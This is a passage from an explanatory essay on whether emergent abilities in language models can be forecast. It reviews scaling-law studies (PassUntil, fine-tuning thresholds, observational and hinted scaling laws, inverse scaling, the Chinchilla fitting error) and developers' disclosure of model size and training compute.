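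They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used those up to 1.5 billion to forecast how the largest would score. They made each forecast twice, once by extrapolating the average score and once by extrapolating the score on each question separately and then averaging.

| Task | Actual score | Forecast from average score | Forecast question by question | Relative error, question by question |
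|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

The abstract gives only the 0.05% figure, the best of the four. The extrapolation was also very short. Hu and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest, with 1.6 times as many parameters as the next, used roughly 2.6 times the compute. It still failed about 94% of its coding attempts and more than 99% of its attempts at the other tasks. So the forecasts all fall on the stretch that looks flat on an ordinary plot, before any steep rise. They show that small models were improving there, which supports the mirage paper, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted the rise.

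Hu and colleagues came close to the test Wei had proposed by forecasting each question separately. For questions that small models almost never solved, the team forecast the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship between the two that they had found on easier questions. They point out that the loss is of little use without the successes measured on those easier questions, because a loss of 1.0 does not correspond to any particular accuracy.

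Some tasks didn't follow the formula even when measured this finely. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success rates increasingly outpaced the formula, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the limit, so there were too few points to judge. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to these tasks afterwards and did not try to forecast them.

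Hu and colleagues also prove that multi-step reasoning cannot cause this acceleration. If the success rate on each step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits success on the whole task, which then improves more slowly than the formula predicts. They suggest instead that a model may contain several competing ways of solving a task. Suppose that in a small model one method works once in 1,000 tries and barely improves with size, while another works once in a million but improves quickly. Small models' scores would reflect almost only the first method, so a forecast based on them would miss the point where the second takes over. A curve with two methods does fit better than a curve with one, but this is weak evidence because a curve with more adjustable constants usually fits better.

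PassUntil works only where guessing almost never succeeds, which rules out multiple choice. Its range is also limited. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), a later study of pass rates, used a series of models trained with less compute to forecast the benchmark pass rate of the one trained with the most. It reports useful forecasts only when the largest model in the series had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Even then, the log pass rate was off by about 10%. For a model with a true pass rate of 20%, that means a forecast of 17% or 23%.

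### Bringing the jump forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took on the harder problem of predicting when an ability will appear using only models that perform at about chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss, and so in weaker models, than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the weaker the models in which the jump appeared.

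The forecast runs this process in reverse. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the loss at which performance began to rise:

threshold loss = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the threshold for models without fine-tuning.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, for which they had many checkpoints. They fitted the formula to the 3-billion model and used the larger two to find the true threshold. The forecast fell within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. They also measured how early a forecast could succeed by leaving out the later checkpoints.

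| Test | Content | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the largest model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Wei had written that some behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. On these four tests, Snell and colleagues predicted the rise from models with about half the compute or less. But their forecasts show where the rise begins, not how high the score will go. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded.

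An error of 0.1 in loss could also mean an error of a factor of two or more in the number of parameters. In a further experiment, they used Meta's LLaMA 2 models, none of which could solve more than 0.16% of the difficult programming problems in a test called APPS. They forecast that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 lower than that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They translated this into about 325 billion parameters, nearly five times as many, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to check the forecast.

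Snell and colleagues rescored MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a continuous metric based on the probability of the correct answer. The jumps remained, as Du's team had found with MMLU, but they could still be forecast by other means.

### Pooling public models

A single model family has too few sizes to trace the shape of a steep curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto therefore combined 77 public models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Hashimoto also co-wrote the emergence paper, so the researchers working on this question don't form two entirely separate groups.

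Training compute is a poor scale for comparing model families, because some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues replaced it with a scale built from the models' results on standard tests. They found that three underlying quantities accounted for about 97% of the variation in those results, and the first alone for nearly 80%. Within each family, the first quantity rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these quantities to the score on the task they wanted to predict.

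They tried this on four BIG-Bench tasks that the emergence paper had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4×10^22 FLOPs) and tested it on the 30 models above that limit. For arithmetic, they had to cut the limit to a quarter, because too many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. GPT-3's arithmetic had only begun to improve at about that level of compute, which supports the emergence paper's remark that thresholds can move.

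On all four tasks, the pooled scores followed a smooth S-curve, and the weaker models' scores predicted the stronger models' scores well. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The formulas held up, although this was an easy test for the strongest models, since any rising S-curve would predict high scores for them on tasks like subtraction.

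This is the best evidence that some of the original jumps looked abrupt because researchers had tested too few models, the mirage paper's third explanation. An important limitation for forecasting is that the method needs a model's scores on other tasks to predict its score on one task. For a model that does not exist yet, someone would first have to predict those other scores from compute, and the errors would add up. The method still suits outsiders because it requires no training, works nearly as well with a well-chosen set of 12 models as with 47, and can include closed models whose compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues used it to predict GPT-4's results on tests of AI agents from the results of weaker models.

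### Why accuracy is harder to predict than likelihood

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, published in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, asks why loss is so much easier to forecast than scores on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and the other two researchers behind the mirage paper wrote it with six colleagues.

Schaeffer and colleagues used only public models. They tested five families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve well-known benchmarks. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. For most families they also tested checkpoints from different points in training, which gave them results at many levels of compute.

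They then followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score. It starts with the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it among everything it could write. Undoing the logarithm gives the plain probability. The next step ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

share of correct option = p(correct option) / sum of p over all listed options

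From these shares come the Brier score and accuracy, which for a single question is the multiple choice grade.

In a hypothetical question with four options, a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30, the most likely wrong option 0.25, and the other two 0.05 each. A larger model gives the correct option 0.40, the same wrong option 0.45, and the other two 0.05 each.

| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
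|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −1.20 | −0.92 | Better |
| Probability of the correct option | 0.30 | 0.40 | Better |
| Share among the four options | 0.46 | 0.42 | Worse |
| Brier score, added over the options (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.57 | Worse |
| Multiple choice grade | 1 | 0 | Worse |

The larger model does better on the two measures that leave out the wrong options and worse on the three that include them. Someone who forecast the rise from 0.30 to 0.40 perfectly would still have got the grade wrong.

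To see how often this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between score and compute for each question and model family. A correlation of 1 means that every increase in compute came with a better score. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used log-likelihood. Converting log-likelihood back to probability doesn't change a rank correlation. When they rescaled the probabilities to the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. The share was about the same for the Brier score and lower for accuracy. The measures ranked in the same order, from most to least predictable, in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, family and statistic that they checked.

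The Brier score's poor results matter to the original dispute because the mirage paper had used that metric in 2023 to turn LaMDA's jumps into gradual curves. Two years later, the same authors concluded that continuous metrics such as the Brier score are not enough to make performance predictable. This doesn't contradict their earlier claim about the shape of the curves, but with it they concede much of the point on which Wei had asked for evidence.

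The study also found that the probabilities of the correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute increased, as Wei's team had seen in LaMDA. This is a reason to be careful with the smooth measures, since part of the steady improvement in log-likelihood may come from models learning what an answer looks like rather than which answer is right. The Pythia models also do no better than chance on a test like MMLU, so a weak link between their compute and their accuracy there is expected.

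It is less clear how much these results limit forecasts of a whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations on individual questions, and an average over thousands of questions can be regular even if most of them are erratic. They argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong options do not simply cancel out, because accuracy depends on whether any single wrong option becomes more probable than the correct one. That is a sound reason why the average probability of wrong options isn't enough. But they made no forecasts, so they could not say how large the resulting errors would be. They propose forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

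### Successes and failures since 2025

Averages over many tasks are easier to predict than single tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found a regular relationship between loss and average performance, and left individual tasks to future work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined the published results for each of the earlier paper's 46 tasks. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret or rose suddenly.

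The same task could also scale differently in different teams' results. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one team's results but went up and down in those of the other team, which had used fewer answer options. Lourie and colleagues needed only published data and released checkpoints for their analysis, and they caution that the two projects may share flaws they missed. The 39% figure applies to one collection of models and tasks, and better methods could raise it.

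A team at Apple reported better results later that year. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute, with the same formula that OpenAI had used for GPT-4's pass rates:

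−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scored zero. They then used results from models trained with up to 6×10^21 FLOPs to forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

This partly answers Wei, but it is slightly awkward for both sides. Krajewski and colleagues could predict the exact scores directly from compute, without a smooth substitute. When they instead used compute to predict a proxy such as loss, and then used the proxy to predict accuracy, the errors of the two steps compounded and the predictions were worse. Their fit also used only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, since lower scores were too noisy, so it starts after the jump has begun. They released all their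 losses and scores, so outsiders can try other formulas on the same data.

Other groups have worked entirely from models trained by others. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a small neural network trained on public checkpoints to predict how accuracy tends to develop. Given a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, the network predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers can expect from a given amount of compute. Estimates from earlier models held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematical reasoning, newer models kept exceeding the estimates for the same compute.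 A forecast based on compute can go out of date when training methods improve, even if the formula was right for the models it came from.

### Hints as a substitute for scale

The longest successful forecast from models scoring near zero came in November 2026. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made the test easier until small models could pass some of it, then used those models' scores to forecast results on the original test. In the simplest versions, a model sees either the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. The hint level H runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (everything shown except, in the first version, the answer).

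They found that a hint acts much like extra compute. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling that they also fit, their formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose β₁ is 2, β₂ is 6 and β₃ is −47. A model trained with 10^20 FLOPs then scores 0.1% without help, 2% with half the solution and 27% with all of it. A model with 10^23 FLOPs scores the same 27% with no help at all. The small models' scores at different hint levels are enough to estimate all three constants, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

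The main experiment used Delphi, a set of open models from the Marin Project. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the original collection as 88 training runs, made for fitting scaling laws to small models and checking them on large ones. On GSM8K, Delphi models score close to zero until about 10^22 FLOPs, and the largest, at 10^23, scores 25.9%. Using models with at most 10^20 FLOPs, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast that score to within 3 points. An S-curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when they added models up to 10^22.

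That is a thousandfold extrapolation from models with almost no sign of the ability, which none of the earlier methods had managed. But it needed a stronger kind of hint, in which a second "teacher" model with the full solution in its prompt influenced the small model's choice of every token. The teacher has to use the same tokens as the model under test, and when van Adrichem and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on other model families, the forecasts were poor.

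The simpler hints worked more widely. Across Delphi and four other open families, on GSM8K and two harder tests, their median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary S-curve. Some of that gap arises because the S-curve does badly with very little data. Fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12%. The main comparison also leaves out cases in which every model in a family scored zero. Those cases would reveal false alarms, and a forecaster would not know in advance which ones to exclude.

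Luck in training remains a problem for any forecast of a single model. Van Adrichem and colleagues had an average error of 3.3 points on Delphi when they used three training runs for almost every level of compute, and 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each level. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of the same size can succeed or fail depending on their random seed.

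Looking inside a model might help predict the jump. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when individual small models would gain an ability during training by watching for internal changes that come before it. But in an artificial language where one such change was useful for another reason, the change appeared in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. A stricter rule that combined several signs gave no false alarms. Howe tested only small models and abilities whose internal precursors were already known, and found that public checkpoints could not be used to test forecasts for individual runs.

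### What outsiders can forecast

Researchers can now forecast some exact scores, which answers the doubt Wei raised in 2023. How far ahead they can forecast them depends mainly on whether smaller models show any trace of the ability.

| Forecast | Starting point | Increase in compute | What an outsider needs to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Problems that all the small models sometimes solved | 1,000 times | Not possible without OpenAI's models |
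| Hu and colleagues | Success rates far below 1% on some tasks | About 2.6 times | A family of small models and a great many samples |
| Snell and colleagues | Scores at or near chance | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Open checkpoints and training examples for the task |
| Ruan and colleagues | Weaker models, some already above chance | Varies with the model | Test scores from public models |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores at least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7 times | The results that Apple released |
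| van Adrichem and colleagues | Scores near zero | 1,000 times on one test | Open models and worked solutions |

Four of the six need only public models or published scores, and Hu's needs only models small enough for a university to train. Outsiders in 2026 can therefore test forecasting methods much more easily than Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could in 2023. But applying these methods to a company's next model usually requires smaller models trained in the same way, which the leading developers rarely publish.

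These methods also all start from a task that somebody has already chosen, with questions and usually answers. Wei's post gives a separate reason for interest in emergence: nobody has tested all possible tasks, so nobody knows the full range of abilities that large models have gained. A better metric can help predict when a model will pass a given test, but it doesn't help researchers decide which tests to write.

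## What only the developers could check

Forecasts on open models do not test the original claims about PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. Schaeffer and colleagues name these three in the mirage paper's limitations section as models they could not query.

The emergence paper summarises its evidence in a table with 23 entries. Ten are abilities that appear with ordinary few-shot prompting, and one of these covers all the BIG-Bench tasks. Of the other nine, four come from GPT-3, three from Gopher, one from Chinchilla and one from PaLM. Schaeffer and colleagues could not rerun the five from Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM because they lacked access to those models. They could query GPT-3, but they collected new answers from it only on arithmetic, not on MMLU or the task involving directions in a grid drawn in text.

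Outsiders had the DeepMind models' scores but not the probabilities behind them. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Wei and colleagues reported that Gopher models perform at chance until the largest, which scores more than 20% above chance. The mirage paper's test would be to rescore the same answers by Brier score, but only DeepMind had the probabilities needed to do that.

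### Word in Context

Rescoring could not have produced some results. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes and about 5×10^23 training FLOPs. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5×10^24 training FLOPs, did better than guessing.

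Before PaLM, the flat scores looked like a limit on this kind of model. With more examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached about 55% on the practice questions, but the gain did not seem to come from scale and did not hold on the official test. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's architecture or training objective caused the flat scores, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later scored above chance without that change, by scaling PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

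This comparison isolates the effect of size better than most in the emergence paper, because Google trained both PaLM models on 780 billion tokens. Size is therefore the likely cause of the improvement. But the larger model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller, and the comparison includes no model of intermediate size, so the scores cannot show that the change was sudden.

The metric might also have hidden earlier progress. Suppose the word has the same meaning in half of the sentence pairs. A model that gives "same" a probability of 0.70 for those pairs and 0.60 for the others will answer "same" every time and score 50%, even though it can partly tell the pairs apart. A larger model that gives 0.70 and 0.45 will score 100%. In 2023 outsiders could have checked GPT-3's probabilities for this kind of bias toward one answer, but only Google could check PaLM's. Rescoring GPT-3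 also would not have shown outsiders that a model with eight times its compute could pass the test.

### Techniques that help only large models

The other 13 entries in the emergence paper's table are techniques. Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it has no effect or lowers performance until a model is large enough. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples include intermediate steps and the model writes out its own before answering. On math word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only in LaMDA models trained with about 10^23 FLOPs or more. Instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised scores only in models trained with around 10^23 FLOPs.

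Claims like these compare two curves, one with the technique and one without, and exact match can distort the gap between them. Suppose an answer takes five steps, and a technique raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.20 to 0.30 in a small model and from 0.70 to 0.80 in a large one. Under exact match, the small model's score rises from 0.03% to 0.24%, and the large model's from 17% to 33%. The technique improves each step by the same amount in both models, but on an ordinary plot it seems to help only the large one.

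In the mirage paper's formula, though, exact match rises whenever the chance of getting each token right rises, so compounding can't make a helpful technique look harmful. If a technique lowers a small model's score, it must have made the model less likely to get tokens right or changed how the researchers score the answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting can do the latter. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried it on PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, using one worked example with or without the reasoning. One task was answering multiple-choice questions with "not" inserted, and another was repeating a sentence exactly, including its mistakes.

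| PaLM parameters | Negated questions, answer only | Negated questions, with reasoning | Repeating mistakes, answer only | Repeating mistakes, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 53.7% | 53.7% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 8 billion | 54.7% | 52.7% | 88.8% | 87.4% |
| 62 billion | 32.7% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 99.3% |
| 540 billion | 61.7% | 89.0% | 98.3% | 98.1% |

On the negated questions, reasoning made no difference to the two smaller models but greatly improved the two larger ones' scores, as the emergence paper would lead one to expect. On the repetition task, reasoning lowered the smallest model's score from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Wei, Kim and colleagues think that a model this small has too little capacity for step-by-step reasoning. That may be right, but the scoring also changed. In their main tests, they counted the option to which the model assigned the higher probability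 as its answer. With reasoning, the model had to write its answer after a set phrase, and they scored it by exact match. A model that never produces the phrase scores zero even if its answer is correct. Reading the small model's answers would show how often this happened, but outsiders could not run the model to get them.

Outside researchers could test some of the claims about techniques. Two of the 13 entries come from GPT-3, including the finding that it reasons step by step without any worked examples, so Schaeffer and colleagues could have tested them. Training a model to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, a size that university researchers can train themselves. The threshold for instruction tuning soon fell, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, when another team got the effect in smaller models with a different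 architecture.

### Declining scores that recovered in larger models

The negated questions and the repetition task came from a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that entrants tried out their ideas on GPT-3. The organisers needed private models to check that a decline was not peculiar to GPT-3, so DeepMind ran the tasks on Gopher and Chinchilla, and Anthropic provided its own models. The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. They gave no first or second prizes, partly because many of the tasks did not show that the failure would matter much in practice.

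One winning entry, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt gives ten examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The model then has to judge a bet such as one with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, which happened to win. The correct answer is that taking the bet was a mistake. Small models guessed, but from about 10^22 FLOPs, models began to judge bets by their outcomes, and their scores fell below chance. The winning entries used loss as their metric, so a scoring threshold is unlikely to have produced the declines.

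Wei, Kim and colleagues, all at Google, then ran the 11 tasks on PaLM. The largest PaLM model was trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as Chinchilla, the most heavily trained model in the contest. Scores still fell with model size on four tasks and rose throughout on one. On the other six, scores fell and then rose, a pattern the researchers call U-shaped.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
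|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Rounding to significant figures | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Drawing a logical inference | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% |
| Repeating mistakes | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Changing the end of a famous quotation | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Negated questions | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% |

The count of six overstates the recovery. On four of these tasks, the largest model still did worse than the smallest, as McKenzie and colleagues note for three of them. Three of the six U-shapes also depend on the 1-billion-parameter model, which was not in the original PaLM paper and was trained by Google on only 40 billion tokens. Without that model, scores on Hindsight Neglect, logical inference and repeating mistakes rise with size.

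Compute does not explain the whole difference between PaLM and the earlier models. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM was trained with about half as much compute as Chinchilla, yet it scored well above the next smaller PaLM on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which DeepMind's models declined strongly. Something else about PaLM, perhaps its training data, may have helped.

Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as judging a bet by its outcome. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the real one. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, scores fall as models learn the distractor task and rise once they learn the real one, so a forecaster with only small and medium-sized models would predict the wrong direction. Scores on TruthfulQA had followed a similar course. Its creators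 found that larger models gave fewer true answers, but Gopher's largest model later did much better than chance.

The recovery also depends on the prompt. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added a single worked example, the trend became flat or U-shaped on all four tasks where performance had still been getting worse with scale. Trends can also reverse in the other direction. McKenzie and colleagues found that performance on a task about resisting instructions hidden in later text improved with model size and then declined.

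GPT-4 showed the sharpest reversal, on Hindsight Neglect. OpenAI plotted the results in the same technical report as its coding forecast. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then reached 100% with GPT-4. OpenAI also sent McKenzie and colleagues GPT-4's results on five other prize tasks. The model did well on three, had mixed results on one and did poorly on the quotation task.

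These results show that GPT-4 could do some tasks on which smaller models had been getting worse, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of scale. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors, and they could not tell whether the version in OpenAI's plot had received further training on human preferences. They also did not know GPT-4's training compute, so they could not place it on the horizontal axis and put its scores in the margin.

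### An error found from a published figure

Outsiders did much better in a dispute over DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, where the data they needed were already in print. The paper is about how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. DeepMind trained over 400 models and estimated the best division in three ways. One was to fit the formula

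L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and A, B, α and β are constants.

Four researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, noticed that this fit disagreed with the other two methods. They did not have DeepMind's data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) they recovered it from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper. They downloaded the figure as vector graphics, read each model's size and training compute from its point's position, and worked out the loss from the point's colour. The colour scale limited them to a precision of about 0.01 in loss. They recovered 245 points and set aside five with unusually high losses that they could not explain.

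Their fit to the same formula gave different constants. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so for each set of constants, the best way to divide a training budget between N and D is the one that minimises L while keeping N × D fixed.

| With Chinchilla's training compute | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best division by DeepMind's fitted constants | About 40 billion | About 2.4 trillion |
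| Best division by the new constants | About 73 billion | About 1.3 trillion |
| What DeepMind actually trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |

DeepMind's own formula therefore implied a quite different model from the one the company had built based on its other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues put the implied ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter under the old constants and 20 under the new ones. They also calculated that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to report one of its estimates to within 0.001, as it had done.

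DeepMind's researchers confirmed the error. One of the lead authors explained that they had averaged the fitting error over the data points instead of adding it up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer. It also stopped early when they estimated the margins of error, which is why those came out so narrow. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published paper added to the error. Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise value, 0.2849, in comments that DeepMind had left in the paper's source file. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding alone changes the formula's data term by about 13%.

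The correction mattered because several other researchers had built on the faulty constants, including one at Epoch who had used them in trying to predict benchmark scores from model size and training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed directly that DeepMind's practical advice still held.

This worked because DeepMind had published results across the whole relevant range of model sizes but had drawn the wrong inference from them. The mirage paper's rescoring of LaMDA was possible for the same reason. Reanalysis can correct an inference from published data, but it can't supply results at sizes that nobody outside has run. Even the corrected formula is imprecise beyond the range of its data. At 10^26 FLOPs, Besiroglu and colleagues could say only that the best ratio was between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter. Word in Context and Hindsight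 Neglect had to be tested on a larger model, and only Google and OpenAI had one.

Published figures are usually less informative than DeepMind's. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many leave out details that other researchers need to reproduce the results.

### What developers disclose in 2026

To redraw and rescore the emergence paper's plots for a current model, an outsider would need the size or training compute of that model and the smaller models in its family, along with their answers and token probabilities.

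Leading developers now publish less of this than DeepMind did in 2022. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing on basic information about their models, a category that includes size. The average total was 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. Part of that drop reflects stricter criteria, but some companies also disclosed less. Meta, for example, released no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*).

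Figures for training compute are even scarcer. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (December 2026), Ritchie went through a timeline of the leading models and found none whose developer had reported this figure. Almost none of the past year's leading models had even a rough outside estimate. Ritchie argues that the companies could release the figures immediately because they already have to track them for regulators. Some companies do publish related information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, but these are no substitute for figures on the compute used to train each model.

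Outside estimates of training compute, where they exist, can be wrong by a factor of 30, which is too large an error for this dispute. The thresholds for arithmetic in GPT-3 and LaMDA were a factor of five apart, and PaLM had used eight times as much compute as GPT-3 when it passed Word in Context. An error that large could make a model at the threshold appear anywhere from far below it to far above it.

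Even a disclosed parameter count would not always be enough to establish a model's scale. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of the network on each token, so they have more parameters for a given amount of compute than models that use all of it. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2022 that no single number measures scale adequately.

A company may sell both a cheap model and an expensive one, but outsiders can't treat them as a family without knowing what text each was trained on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the source of the Stanford scores, lists training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies disclose least. A customer's queries may also go to more than one model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) notes that a benchmark it cites scored two leading closed models as "deployed systems with fallbacks", which suggests that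 another model could have answered some of the questions.

Many APIs did not return token probabilities in 2024. An API that returns probabilities for only the few most probable tokens is of limited use here, because early progress would show up in the probability of the correct token, which may not be among those few when a small model is bad at a task.

Models with downloadable weights remove several of these obstacles. Anyone with enough hardware can count the parameters, calculate the probability of any token, save every answer and score it by any metric. OpenAI withdrew GPT-3, but a developer can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. Mozilla reports that open models trail the closed leaders by about four months. Open models now include some close to PaLM in size, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Once the models were running, an outsider could therefore look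 for a jump on Word in Context and rescore the answers in an afternoon.

Outside researchers cannot tell from a model's weights how much training it had. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens has used about 8×10^23 FLOPs, while one trained on 15 trillion has used about 6×10^24. The first figure is close to Chinchilla's compute and the second is more than twice PaLM's, yet the two weight files would be the same size. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all release weights, ranked in the bottom half of the Stanford index.

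A few research projects publish everything. Pythia and Delphi include their training data and models of many sizes, which is why so many of the later tests used them. But the largest Delphi model was trained with 10^23 FLOPs, a third of GPT-3's compute and a twenty-fifth of PaLM's. Outsiders can now study a jump in arithmetic performance with complete information, but they have to work with incomplete information to study a jump at the scale where PaLM passed the Word in Context benchmark.

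Outsiders can control one newer kind of scale, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse as they reason longer. Researchers can vary how long a single model reasons, so they don't need smaller models from the same family or the model's parameter count. Such experiments can show whether more reasoning helps or hurts, but not what a larger model would do.

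## How the finding was reported and where the dispute stands

Outside researchers could explain some of the published jumps but not others, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in the limitations section of the mirage paper. They warn readers not to interpret anything in the paper "as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities". Their message, they write, is that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". Many readers came away with a much stronger claim, partly because other passages in the paper are bolder.

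### The paper's own wording

Schaeffer and colleagues make their strongest claim in a figure caption. They begin by writing that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's chosen metrics", but end with the weaker claim that the choice of metrics can explain them. The derivation is enough to support the weaker claim. To show that a metric created a particular jump, they had to rescore the models' answers, which they did for only two arithmetic tasks in GPT-3 and four tasks in LaMDA. Elsewhere they more cautiously describe metric choice as "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities".

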